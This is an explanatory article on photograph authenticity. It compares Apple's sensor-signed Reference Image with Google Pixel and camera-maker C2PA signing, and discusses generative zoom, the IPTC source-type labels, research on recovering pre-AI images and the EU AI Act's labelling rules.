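Even an intact record depends on Google's account of what its camera did. Google makes the phone, writes the camera app, runs the authority that certifies the phone's keys, and chooses the description for each shooting mode. If Google decides that a new kind of processing is ordinary photography, the phone will sign "captured with a camera" and every check will succeed. The signature still makes Google answerable for the description, and researchers can compare that description with what the camera produces. But they can't easily see what the sensor recorded before processing, because the credentials on an ordinary Pixel photograph cover only the finished picture.

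## The case for proving what the sensor saw: Apple and the signing cameras

A Pixel's record describes what happened to a picture, and viewers have to trust it. Another approach is to keep a signed copy of what the sensor recorded, with as little processing as possible, so that people can compare it with the finished photograph and see the changes for themselves.

If someone removes a wedding ring from a photograph, viewers can't learn that from a label such as "Edited with AI tools". A viewer who has the original can see the ring and decide whether its removal matters. This works whichever program removed the ring and whether or not it used AI, so nobody has to define an AI edit first.

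A signed original is also useful when people deny that a genuine picture is real. Labels on AI edits don't help the photographer then, because the photographer needs to show that there were no edits. Gregory, of the human rights group WITNESS, has campaigned for signing cameras for more than a decade. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as false. They wanted every camera to have a "Proof Mode", and raised the idea with Apple around 2016.

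Apple's version, Apple Reference Image, went on sale with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on 18 September 2026.

### Why Apple went beyond C2PA

Apple (2026) explains its reasons in *Apple Reference Image: A New Approach for Verified Photography*, which its security and camera teams published on 15 September. Apple mainly objects that systems based on C2PA sign and attach provenance too late, after the camera's software has processed the picture. An attacker who controlled the operating system could replace the picture before the camera signed it, and one who tampered with the hardware could feed false pixels into the connection from the sensor. The signature would be valid in both cases. Apple adds that a failure anywhere later in the editing chain can also spoil the record, and that a viewer can't detect the failure.

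Apple's solution is to sign the sensor's raw readings immediately and process them later, on servers whose software experts can examine. The readings need demosaicing and a correction for the lens's darker corners before anyone can view them as a picture.

Apple also objects that provenance data can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a particular person or device, and that earlier systems relied on the device's ordinary operating system for the time. These are weaker criticisms of the Pixel 10, which uses a new key for every picture and has a separate secure clock. But the Pixel signs a picture only after processing it, so Apple's main complaint still applies. Apple wants to prevent the kind of failure that let Buchanan pass off an AI-generated image as an unedited Pixel photograph.

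### How the phone makes a digital negative

The owner turns the feature on in the phone's camera settings and then must select Reference mode before taking the picture. The sensor restarts in a special state in which it signs the pixel data immediately after capture and its own firmware can't alter the data. The operating system receives the data only after it is signed, so if anyone tampered with the data later, it would no longer match the signature.

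Each sensor generates its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half, according to Gregory. The Secure Enclave, a security processor in the phone's main chip, separately signs the few facts about the picture that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom. Apple also links the two components' keys during manufacture (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*), so its servers can later check that both signatures came from the same phone.

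Apple dates the picture with two time limits instead of one clock reading. The phone collects a signed token from Apple's time-stamp service every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. It puts this token in the negative with the sensor data, which shows that it made the negative after Apple issued the token. After the shot, the phone requests another token to set the latest possible time. If the tokens date from 14:02 and 14:11, the phone must have taken the picture within those nine minutes.

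MacTechNews' *Nachweislich echte Fotos* gives 15 minutes as the longest possible window, but that is only the average interval between tokens. A hiker who has no signal from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. will have a window of about eight hours. If Apple can't verify the earlier token, it substitutes 31 March 2026, because the feature didn't exist before then. A window of several months may still prove that a picture is recent, but it can't show whether someone took it before or after a particular event.

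The phone saves the signed data in DNG, a common format for raw photographs, and links the file to the ordinary picture. Apple calls this file a secure digital negative. The owner can keep it indefinitely or give it to someone else undeveloped.

### How Apple develops it

When the owner asks for a reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process data without anyone, including Apple, seeing it. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong together. A neural network also calculates a confidence score for whether the readings have the physical characteristics of real sensor data.

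The servers then demosaic the picture, adjust its tones and compress it as a JPEG. Apple's signing service signs the result with the same signature it uses for every reference image, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. Rechsteiner reports that the signature combines RSA-3072, an established method, with ML-DSA-87, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Signatures need to last because photographs can become evidence long after someone takes them.

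Viewers still have to trust that the servers change nothing important. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that experts can examine the servers' software. Rechsteiner describes the code as available for public inspection, with every version in use recorded in a tamper-proof log, but MacTechNews reports that Apple will show it to security researchers and not to the general public. Most viewers couldn't assess the code themselves and will depend on someone else having done so.

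Once the servers have developed a negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. According to MacTechNews, Apple has documented the process so that the same raw data can always produce the same picture. Nobody can repeat the process without the negative, so a photographer who expects a dispute should probably keep it.

The Photos app keeps the finished reference image beside the ordinary photograph, and the owner can switch between them. The owner can still edit the ordinary photograph but not the reference image.

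### What the comparison reveals about automatic processing

Apple presents the comparison as a way to find edits, but it can also show what the camera changed automatically. An ordinary iPhone 18 Pro photograph goes through a new processing system that Apple advertises as producing sharper and more detailed shots. The reference image skips most of this processing. The sensor does no demosaicing, tone mapping or compression, and the servers later do only what is needed to make the picture viewable.

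This could help with errors like the altered licence plate. If a phone made the same mistake and the owner had a reference image, a viewer could compare the two, see a blur where the ordinary photograph had a crisp letter, and know not to rely on the letter. Edit labels don't cover this. A Pixel label can disclose the generative zoom, but not which letter changed.

Rechsteiner expects reference images to look less brilliant than ordinary iPhone photographs because they get only basic processing, so the two pictures may differ in colour, contrast and noise even if nobody has edited anything. A person missing from one picture will stand out, but a small retouch may be hard to find among these harmless differences.

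The ordinary photograph can also be a better guide to the scene than the reference image, because merging several frames can bring out real detail that one noisy frame lacks. If the reference image comes from a single exposure, as Apple's description suggests, a number plate that is readable only in the ordinary photograph could be real detail recovered by merging, or it could be invented. Comparing the two images would show that they differ, but not which of these is the reason.

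Some processing remains in the reference image too. Demosaicing still estimates the missing colours, and tone mapping still affects how much detail is visible in the shadows. RedShark News' *Apple RAW 9 brings machine learning denoising to Core Image* describes how Apple's software for raw photographs now builds machine-learning noise reduction into the demosaicing stage. It is unclear whether Apple's servers use that software for reference images, but if they do, a trained model influences even the "negative" that people are supposed to check against.

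Even so, reference images considerably narrow the argument over automatic processing. Critics can examine a short list of steps, and in principle the code that carries them out, instead of asking whether a dozen or more undisclosed steps altered a photograph.

### Gregory's assessment

Gregory considers Reference Image the most reliable capture method so far for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. Apple briefed him before the launch, which may have coloured his view, but he also helped develop C2PA's guiding principles and has no obvious reason to favour a rival to it.

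He gives Apple credit for basing the check on cryptography, so that a picture either passes or fails, whereas AI detectors give only a probability. He also likes that Apple doesn't link trust in a picture to the photographer's identity or collect location data to verify it. Someone documenting abuses can prove that a photograph is genuine without signing it by name. He praises Apple for planning what to do if the system fails, since it can withdraw its approval of a single picture or of everything from one sensor.

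The confidence score is an exception to the pass-or-fail rule. It comes from an AI model whose workings Apple keeps secret. If pictures from one camera differ too much from what the sensor should produce, Apple can revoke them all. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help attackers. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring how often the model rejects genuine photographs, and a photographer whose pictures lost their status by mistake might struggle to find out why.

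Gregory's main technical question concerns photographs of screens, which a Pixel will sign as camera captures. He notes that specialist capture apps have checked for this trick for some time, but that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis does. The published description gives some reason to doubt it, because the score tests whether the data came from a real sensor, and the data in a photograph of a screen does. Developers raised the same problem in online discussions, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

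Staged scenes are an even harder problem. If actors pretend to fight in the street, the reference image will accurately show people who appear to be fighting. Better fraud detection can't fix that, and Rechsteiner rightly describes the system as proof of where a picture came from, not of what really happened in front of the lens.

Showing people the original can also expose someone the edit was meant to protect. Photographers sometimes blur a witness's face, and the reference image still contains it. To prove that the blur was the only change, they would have to reveal the face, at least to an editor or a court. A written record of the edit would be weaker proof but safer to publish.

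### Who can use it

Reference mode works only with the main camera of two phones, the cheaper of which costs $1,199 in the United States. It doesn't cover selfies or telephoto pictures. The telephoto gap is significant because invented detail is most likely to matter in distant subjects, although the main camera's digital zoom may cover some of them.

Owners also have to choose the mode in advance. That suits a journalist on assignment or someone documenting damage for an insurer. A passer-by who sees an arrest and grabs a phone will probably take an ordinary photograph, and no setting can create a signed negative afterwards, so the lack of a reference image shouldn't arouse suspicion.

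At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and Apple cited regulatory requirements as the reason. People in the European Union couldn't take reference images but could develop and view them, so an editor in Paris could develop a negative that a photographer sent from New York. The EU restriction was still in place on 13 October, when Fabry (2026) described the feature in *Apple Reference Image*.

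### Cameras from Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon

Makers of dedicated cameras began signing photographs before Apple did, mostly for news photography. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, which describes a project with partners including Canon and Reuters, compares the signed record to a "birth certificate" for the picture. Secure hardware in the camera holds the private key, and the records follow the C2PA standard.

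The companies offer signing to different groups of users. Leica built it into the M11-P in 2023, and any owner of that camera can switch it on. Sony has offered it mainly to news organisations, which need a licence to activate it. Canon added C2PA to its EOS R1 and R5 Mark II in 2025, also intending it for newsrooms. Nikon started a service for owners of its Z6III the same year.

A news agency can use such a signature to check a file from one of its photographers before publishing it. The agency knows the photographer, receives the file directly and can ask questions, so it doesn't depend on the signature alone. Someone who finds the picture on social media has none of these advantages.

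Unlike Apple's published design, Sony's system can record depth information with the picture, which helps a newsroom tell a real scene from a flat screen. The depth information doesn't help detect staged scenes.

Most of these cameras sign a picture they have already processed. This is less of a problem than on a phone, because a camera with a large sensor depends less on computation. Still, the viewer gets a trustworthy history of the file but no second picture to compare it with. Many professionals keep raw files and can produce them on request, which serves a similar purpose for an editor who trusts the photographer.

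### Nikon's revocation

In September 2025, within weeks of the launch of Nikon's service, a photographer showed that a Z6III could put a valid signature on a picture that should not have received one. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

The camera had signed something it should have refused, although the cryptography worked. A signature is only as reliable as the system that controls what gets signed. Apple tries to reduce this risk by having the sensor sign the image before other software can alter the pixels. That protects against a class of mistakes, but most of what is known about the design comes from Apple, and Nikon's assurances to its customers also seemed sound until someone tested them.

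Revoking every certificate was the safe choice, but it also withdrew Nikon's backing from genuine photographs. A newspaper that had relied on one of those signatures would have needed other evidence. Apple can instead revoke a single picture, or all those from one sensor, and it promises to do so without exposing the photographer. But revocation helps only if the viewer's software checks for it, and screenshots saved earlier will continue to circulate.

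### Dependence on Apple

Narrow revocation creates a privacy risk. To cancel every picture from one sensor, Apple's system must have some way to match those pictures with each other, even though outsiders can't. InfoQ reports that developers questioned an anonymity guarantee that depends on Apple's cloud. Apple has taken precautions, such as sending time-stamp requests through a relay that hides the phone's internet address, but a photographer whose safety depends on anonymity still has to trust that they work.

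Apple also makes the sensor, certifies its key, runs the clock, develops the negative, judges whether it looks fraudulent and signs the result. If Apple closed the service, people with undeveloped negatives would have no official way to turn them into reference images.

Viewing reference images also requires an Apple device, which Rechsteiner says must run iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27. Apple lets other companies' apps display the images, but the tools it has released for this run on its own systems. Someone with a Windows computer and an Android phone would have to trust another person's account of the comparison, although the feature was meant to make that unnecessary.

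Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* warned of a closed system, because the code in a test version of iOS didn't use C2PA. Google and Sony sit on C2PA's steering committee, but Apple is not on the list of members in IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*. A newsroom that receives pictures from iPhones, Pixels and Sony cameras will therefore need at least two ways to check them.

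The two systems could work together. An editing program could in principle name the reference image as the source in a C2PA record, then log the crop, the retouching and the caption. Viewers would get Apple's evidence of what the sensor recorded and a history of later changes, in a format that other companies' software could read.

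## Whether automatic processing differs from editing, and how it is labelled

Samsung, Google and Apple all have to decide where taking a photograph ends and altering it begins. Some people who build phone cameras doubt that such a boundary exists.

### The argument that no picture is real

Samsung released its Galaxy S24 phones with Generative Edit in early 2024, and TechRadar asked Patrick Chomet, the company's head of customer experience, to defend the feature. Image Sensors World (2024) reproduces part of the interview, in which Chomet brought up the previous year's dispute over Samsung's pictures of the moon and said that "there is no such thing as a real picture", because a sensor only leads to a reproduction of the scene. He continued, "There is no real picture, full stop" (*Let's compare Apple, Google and Samsung's definitions of a photo*).

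Isaac Reynolds, who leads Google's Pixel camera team, made a narrower claim in 2025 about the diffusion model in the Pixel 10 Pro's zoom. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts," he told Johnson in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*. Artefacts are flaws left by processing, such as halos around edges. Phone cameras have long used algorithms to identify subjects and improve detail, and engineers have removed the resulting flaws in later updates. Reynolds sees diffusion as another such algorithm. Chris Patrick, who runs the phone business at the chipmaker Qualcomm, also rejected a simple split between real and fake images in an interview published as *'It's not as simple as real image and fake image'*.

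The argument is stronger than Chomet's slogan suggests. Turning sensor readings into a picture requires estimates, as in demosaicing, and choices about brightness and colour. Trained networks replaced the older methods one step at a time, so there was no single point at which photographs became a different kind of thing. A rule against "AI" would cover harmless noise reduction but not a misleading crop.

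A disclosure rule based on whether the user or the camera started the change also has problems. Google's Zoom Enhance is an editing tool in Google Photos that sharpens part of an existing picture. Peyman Milanfar of Google described it as the first image-to-image diffusion model built to run entirely on a phone, 9to5Google reported. A year later, Google put a diffusion model in the camera app. Suppose one person photographs a distant church and then uses Zoom Enhance, while another zooms in with the camera app before taking the picture. Both pictures may contain stonework generated by a model, and it would be odd to disclose this only for the first.

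This shows that asking whether software has processed a photo, or who pressed the button, is a poor test. It doesn't show that every test fails, as Chomet's conclusion requires. PetaPixel's *Yes, Mr. Samsung Exec, There is Such a Thing as a 'Real' Photo* (2024) rejected that conclusion within days. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Samsung's own S24, which was already stamping "AI-generated content" on edited pictures. That label would have little point if every picture were equally unreal.

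### Apple's definition

Jon McCormack of Apple took a contrary view in September 2024, calling a photograph "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened". His examples, in MacStories' *Apple's Definition of a "Photo"*, ranged from a fancy cup of coffee to a child's first steps. He said much the same in 2026 while presenting Apple's new generative tools, according to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*.

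Reynolds had told Wired a month before McCormack's first statement that some Pixel edits produce a picture "authentic to your memory", though perhaps not to "a particular millisecond". Their positions are closer than they sound, because McCormack's definition concerns the event rather than the pixels. It covers an AI-enhanced picture of a distant hotel, because the hotel was there, and a group photograph assembled from several moments, because the gathering took place. Viewers cannot use either definition to judge which details are reliable, which they need to know before trusting a number plate in a photograph.

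More recently, Reynolds has treated authenticity partly as a matter of taste. In an article by David Imel that Gruber (2026) quotes, Reynolds said that a growing number of people want pictures that are "more authentic or traditional, by their definition". Google responded with the Pixel 11's Camera Looks feature, which changes how the phone captures and styles pictures. It may please people who dislike the usual phone style, but a less polished look doesn't show where the detail came from. A photograph can be noisy and soft despite heavy processing, or clean because the phone faithfully merged eight frames.

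### Where the detail comes from

Photographs can be placed on a scale by how much of their visible detail depends on light from the scene and how much on other pictures used to train a model. The two ends of the scale are clearly different, but nobody can say exactly where to divide them.

Demosaicing produces three colour values for every one that the sensor measured, but a phone at 100x zoom can produce far more. Google says the Pixel 10 Pro's telephoto camera has a 5x lens and 48 megapixels. At 100x, the phone uses a twentieth of the frame's width and height, which is one four-hundredth of its area, or about 120,000 measurements. If the finished picture has 12 million pixels, it needs 36 million colour values, or 300 for each measurement. Merging eight frames would reduce that to about 38.

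A high ratio doesn't prove that the image contains invented detail. Ordinary enlargement calculates just as many values, but it blends neighbouring ones, which produces a blur that viewers can see lacks detail. A generative model produces crisp edges and textures instead, and any part of them that the sensor data doesn't determine must come from the model's training.

One way to find detail that a model has invented is to run the model repeatedly on the same input. For Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use of AI yet* (2025), a reviewer used a diffusion model to enlarge a low-resolution picture of a face eight times with identical settings. The eyes, eyebrows and hairline differed between versions. The input was the same each time, so it can't have determined those differences. The reviewer didn't use Google's own model, so the test illustrates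 diffusion in general. Identical results also wouldn't prove that a model had invented nothing, because it can invent the same detail every time.

Masud and colleagues separated the two sources of detail differently. They used Real-ESRGAN, a published network for enlarging pictures. Its developers first trained it only to match the true picture, then trained it further with an adversarial loss, which also rewards output that looks real. Masud and colleagues treated output from the first stage as authentic and output from the finished network, which turned one person's brown eyes green, as containing invented content.

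That example is the best reply to Reynolds. Viewers can often recognise a halo around a roof as a flaw, whereas green eyes look like a fact about the person. So the new algorithm's mistakes differ from the old ones in a way that matters for disclosure, even if engineers see both as errors to reduce. Intermediate cases, where a network makes hair or grass slightly crisper than the data justifies, are still disputed, and this test won't settle all of them.

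### The moon photographs

The dispute that Chomet mentioned came from an experiment in March 2023. A Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon until the fine detail was gone, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor from across a dark room with a Samsung phone. The phone's picture showed crisp craters, which can't have come from the scene because the blurred picture no longer contained them.

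PetaPixel reports that users accused Samsung of overlaying something on their moon pictures, and that Samsung denied it. Samsung said that a feature called Scene Optimizer recognises the moon, combines several frames and then uses a trained model to enhance the detail. AppleInsider nevertheless calls the result "a composite, not photography". Pasting in a stored image is technically different from running a network that has learned what the moon looks like, but the difference is small for a viewer, because in both cases the craters come from other photographs of the moon.

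Samsung has a decent defence. The moon always turns nearly the same face to Earth, so the added craters are probably close to where the real ones are. The picture can therefore be accurate about the moon but still be poor evidence of what the phone recorded that night. That accuracy is enough for most owners, but not for someone who had caught something unusual, such as the flash of a meteorite hitting the surface, because nothing in a model's training on ordinary moons would lead it to preserve the flash.

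Software can invent accurate detail for the moon more easily than for almost any other subject. AppleInsider points out that no database can predict the shape of a particular street sign or power line.

### Zoom that generates detail

Google's Pro Res Zoom, on the Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL, applies the same idea to almost anything distant. It starts past 30x zoom and works up to 100x, using a diffusion model that runs on the phone after the shot. Reynolds told Johnson that early versions took about a minute and that his team had cut that to four or five seconds.

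Below that range, Pixel phones have usually gained extra detail by combining the frames of a burst instead. The owner's hand trembles slightly, so each frame samples the scene at slightly different points. Android Authority says this recovers real additional detail, whereas a diffusion model fills in what should statistically be there.

The newer Pixel 11 Pro has a similar division but raises the zoom limit to 120x. Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* explains that past 30x the phone takes several frames and uses generative AI to rebuild the image with "new, detail-rich pixels". This is a plainer admission than Reynolds's remark about algorithms. The same page loosely calls 30x the "optical range", but the Pixel 11 series launch post lists a 5x telephoto lens, so software has to supply the rest.

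Google has added three safeguards to the feature, each a partial concession to its critics. The software does not enhance any person it detects, only the rest of the picture. Google told Android Authority that this was to prevent "inaccurate representation", a concern that also applies to signs and number plates. The phone also saves the unenhanced picture beside the new one so the owner can compare them. The enhanced version gets the AI-editing label, so Google classes the process as an edit, although Reynolds calls it just another algorithm.

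It is unclear how often the model makes mistakes. Android Authority published an enhanced picture of a hotel in Phoenix that kept a stain on the building in the right place, and a picture of the moon that seemed to match what the reviewer had seen. AppleInsider reproduces a less successful picture by the writer John Scalzi, in which the zoom couldn't resolve the lettering on wooden signs. Google recommends the longest zoom range for landscapes and landmarks, and suggests staying between 30x and 60x for wildlife, probably because fur is harder to imitate than brick.

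A handful of samples can't establish an error rate. Comparing the enhanced picture with the blurry original is also a weak check, because the original doesn't show the fine detail in question. Masud and colleagues give an example of a stronger check, in which a second photograph, taken from closer, confirmed that an AI enlargement of distant text had changed the word "mail" to "mall". Most owners who zoom to 100x can't make this check, because they zoom when they can't get closer.

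Like Google's Pixel, the OnePlus 13 and OPPO Find X8 phones fill in missing detail at extreme distances, using what OPPO calls AI Telescope Zoom, according to Android Authority. It is unclear whether their files disclose this. If they don't, a viewer comparing a labelled Pixel picture with an unlabelled OPPO one might well conclude that the OPPO had recorded more of the scene, even though both phones had filled in detail and only Google had disclosed it.

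### Group photographs from several moments

Pixel phones can also change a picture without generating anything. Auto Best Take, on the Pixel 10, starts when the phone detects that the owner is taking a group photo. It examines up to 150 frames over several seconds to find one in which everyone looks good. If it can't find one, it blends faces from different frames, according to Google.

The faces and the gathering in a blended group photo are real, but the photo may misrepresent how people reacted to each other. A woman may appear to be smiling at her brother's joke when she had looked away until he finished. Few families will mind, but it could matter more in a picture of two politicians meeting, or in one that a parent presents in a custody dispute.

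Long exposures and panoramas also combine moments, which is a good argument against a firm line between processing and editing. A panorama records one side of a street several seconds before the other, so a person walking along it can appear twice. But a panorama records whatever is there as the phone turns, while Auto Best Take selects the moments when people's faces look most flattering. That selection makes it less like an exposure, and it seems reasonable to disclose it.

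Best Take used to combine faces only when the owner chose to, and Google labelled the results "Composite of captured elements", as 9to5Google reported in 2024. The Pixel 10 can now combine faces without being asked, so the owner has more need of a notice. It is unclear which description these automatic composites get.

Apple has offered a more cautious tool for the same problem. Android Authority notes that iPhone owners can scroll through the frames of a Live Photo, a short recording made around each shot, and pick one where everyone is looking at the camera. The best frame may still show somebody with half-closed eyes, but all the expressions in it were captured at the same moment.

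### What the source-type codes cover

Google's labels are based on IPTC's digital source types. IPTC created the list in 2008, mainly to distinguish digital photographs from scans of prints or negatives. At that time, one code covered everything made with software. IPTC added more detailed codes in 2022, as generative AI spread, and revised them in September 2024.

In that revision, IPTC retired a code for "minor human edits" because deciding what counts as minor is subjective. Chomet and Reynolds describe the same problem, but IPTC still distinguished between pictures, using whether the editing tool was generative instead of the size of the edit.

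Five of the current codes bear on phone photographs. IPTC defines them as follows:

- **Digital capture** is media "captured from a real-life source using a digital camera or digital recording device".
- **Multi-frame computational capture** results from "capturing multiple frames from a real-life source" and then "automatically merging them into a single frame". The merging uses "digital signal processing techniques and/or non-generative AI", and IPTC expressly includes the HDR processing common in phones.
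- **Algorithmically-altered media** means "modification or correction by algorithm without changing the main content", where the change was "initiated or configured by a human". Sharpening and noise reduction are the examples.
- **Composite of captured elements** is a mix of several elements "that are all captures of real life".
- **Edited using Generative AI** covers "augmentation, correction or enhancement using a Generative AI model", such as inpainting, or outpainting beyond the original borders.

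A phone might record a single frame and automatically sharpen it with a trained network. "Digital capture" is true of the result, but it would be equally true if the phone had done no sharpening. "Computational capture" doesn't fit because there was only one frame. "Algorithmically-altered" describes the change well, but it requires a human to have configured the change, and nobody asked for this one. One could argue that an engineer at the manufacturer "configured" the network, but by that standard a human configured every default in every camera, and the condition would exclude nothing.

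If the network is generative, the code "Edited using Generative AI" fits, because its definition doesn't require a person to start the edit, even though the name suggests one. The gap is therefore limited to automatic enhancement of a single frame by a trained model that isn't generative, which no code covers exactly.

It is harder to decide which models are generative, because the definitions don't explain the term. A diffusion model clearly qualifies. A sharpening network trained partly on perceptual or adversarial losses can invent detail in the same way, but its maker may never have called it generative AI, in which case the label depends on the maker's choice of words. IPTC's guidance lists the "denoise" feature in Google Photos under "Algorithmically-altered", with a note that the feature may or may not use generative AI. So a generative model can apparently fall under this milder code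 as long as the main content stays the same, and reasonable people will disagree about whether one letter on a sign is main content.

Group photographs have the opposite problem, because two codes fit. A blend by Auto Best Take is a composite of captured elements, but it also matches the definition of computational capture almost word for word, since it automatically merges several frames from a real-life source without generative AI. The choice matters because viewers can learn from the composite code that the picture combines separate elements, whereas computational capture is also the code for an ordinary Pixel snapshot.

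IPTC probably didn't intend the second reading. When it announced the Pixel 10's support for the codes, its example of computational capture was a phone that merges several exposures of different brightness into a better picture. It contrasted this with a photograph edited by AI "at a human's instruction". Pro Res Zoom and Auto Best Take fall between those two descriptions, since the camera does more than balance the exposure and the owner gives no instruction.

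A maker could use more than one code. The web vocabulary Schema.org's copy of the list, *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, doesn't declare the codes mutually exclusive, though it notes that some combinations would contradict each other. But Lynch and Hanna write that Pixel Camera attaches the appropriate description "for each capture mode". If the phone picks the code by mode alone, an Auto Best Take picture that uses one good frame gets the same code as one that blends five.

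The codes don't seem to have changed since. IPTC last modified its entry for *Algorithmically-altered media* on 23 October 2024, and its user guide, which covers a version of the standard approved in October 2025, still lists 2024 as the year of the latest update to the codes. The 2025 version added fields for the name and version of an AI system. IPTC designed them for AI-generated images, but a phone maker could use them to name the model its camera uses for zoom.

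### Six operations compared

The table applies the codes to a Pixel 10, because Google has published more than other makers about what its labels mean. The last two columns give the wording in Google Photos, which a later viewer sees only if the file still has its credentials.

| Operation | Who starts it | Is content generated? | Source-type code | What the owner sees | What a later viewer sees |
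|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame merging | Camera | No | Multi-frame computational capture | "Media captured with a camera" | The same |
| Learned noise reduction on a single frame | Camera | Depends on how the maker trained the model | No exact code if the model isn't generative; code used unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Automatic face selection (Auto Best Take) | Camera | No, but a blend combines different moments | Unknown; two codes fit a blend | Unknown | Unknown |
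| Diffusion zoom (Pro Res Zoom) | Camera, once the owner zooms past 30x | Yes | Probably "Edited using Generative AI"; not confirmed | "Edited with AI tools", with the original saved beside it | "Edited with AI tools", without the original unless the owner sends it |
| Crop | Owner | No | Unknown; "Human-edited media" is the closest | "Edited with non-AI tools" | The same |
| Object removal (Magic Eraser) | Owner | Yes | "Edited using Generative AI" | "Edited with AI tools" | The same |

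The codes for frame merging and object removal come from the files Bray inspected. The entry for diffusion zoom is inferred from Google's wording and from Bray's note that the computational-capture code appears only when no generative AI was involved.

Google gives the same label to the two operations that generate content, although different parties start them, so it is in effect sorting by what happened to the picture. That is the better principle, but the table also shows that someone who reads "Edited with AI tools" can't tell whether the owner deliberately erased a person or zoomed in on a bird.

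Who started the change still matters because it affects whether the photograph's owner knows about it. An owner who removes a passer-by knows that the picture is altered, so only later viewers need to be told. When the camera invents a letter on a number plate, the owner doesn't know either, and may pass the picture to an insurer or the police in good faith. Masud and colleagues warn that such a picture could be used as evidence against the owner of a car with the invented number. If anything, automatic changes to content need disclosure more than deliberate ones, yet a rule that covers only editing tools exempts the automatic ones.

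### Marking invented detail at the moment of capture

A label for the whole picture can't show which details to distrust. The camera could record this, because it briefly holds both the image that goes into the generative model and the image that comes out. Earlier work by Punnappurath and colleagues used both images to produce a mask, a map of which pixels were possibly invented, which the phone would store in the file. A viewer could then see, for example, that the model had altered the number plate but not the rest of the car.

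Because the mask doesn't show what was there before, Masud and colleagues propose storing enough information to undo the generative step. Just after the shot, the camera would adjust a very small neural network until it could predict the difference between the image before and after that step, then save the network in the photograph's metadata. Anyone who received the file could run the network on the finished picture and subtract the predicted difference. The extra 180 kilobytes fit inside an ordinary JPEG.

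In a test on pictures of about 12 megapixels, the recovered image had a typical error of about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255 compared with the original (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.1 decibels). Storing a compressed copy of the difference instead gave a worse result, even at more than twice the size. The method restored characters that AI enlargement had changed, including "GQB" on a plate, which had become "608", though the researchers picked those examples by hand.

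The researchers also tried to recover the earlier image without any stored data, using a much larger network that saw only the finished picture. For photographs taken in low light, the typical error rose from about 4 brightness levels to about 18, because the finished picture doesn't show how dark the original was. This is a strong argument for disclosure by the camera, since viewers can't reconstruct the earlier image from the finished one.

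The method isn't ready for phones. Adjusting the network took about three seconds on a powerful desktop processor, and the researchers haven't tested it on a handset. They also left protection against tampering to others, although a signed C2PA manifest might provide it. Google's practice of saving the unenhanced zoom picture is simpler and more accurate, but that file stays with the owner, whereas the small network would be stored inside the shared photograph.

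The manufacturer has to decide which step to make reversible. Masud and colleagues chose digital zoom and low-light enhancement because invented content is most likely there. They treat the image that enters the generative model as authentic, although the camera may already have merged, demosaiced and cleaned it.

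## Where the law draws the line between editing and alteration

Phone makers can no longer decide entirely for themselves which changes to disclose. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and related duties took effect in the European Union and California on 2 August 2026. Legislators were mainly worried about deepfakes and wholly invented media, so their rules are awkward to apply to phone cameras.

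Three photographs show where the rules differ. In the first, the phone automatically brightened a dark street. In the second, the phone's zoom used a diffusion model to add detail to a distant building. In the third, the owner used a generative tool to erase a person.

### The EU's separate duties for makers and users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A phone maker is the provider of the editing tools it ships.

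Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers must mark images that their systems generate or manipulate, in a form that software can read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a picture can need a mark even if AI made only part of it. The mark can be a watermark or metadata, and providers don't have to add a visible label. But they must give people who may see the picture a way to read the mark, so a secret watermark with no detector would break the rule. They don't have to keep a history of the file, so Google's records of ordinary photographs go beyond what the Act requires.

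Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning anyone who uses AI professionally, to disclose any deepfakes they make with it. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone.

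Most phone owners have no duty under Article 50(4), because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The European Commission applies this exemption even to deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity. Regularly earning money from an activity makes it professional, so an estate agent who retouches pictures of houses can't use the exemption. For a family photograph, the maker's hidden mark is the only disclosure the Act can require. Social networks that merely distribute the picture have no duty under Article 50 to show or keep the mark, although the Commission strongly encourages them to do both.

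Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Standard editing and substantial changes

Article 50(2) has two exemptions that matter for photographs. As set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, one covers AI that only helps with "standard editing". The other covers AI that does not substantially change the input or its meaning, which the Act calls its semantics.

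The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. It considers a change substantial if it significantly affects the content's meaning, style or intent, and this has to be judged case by case. If a tool can make both trivial and substantial changes, only the pictures it changes substantially need a mark.

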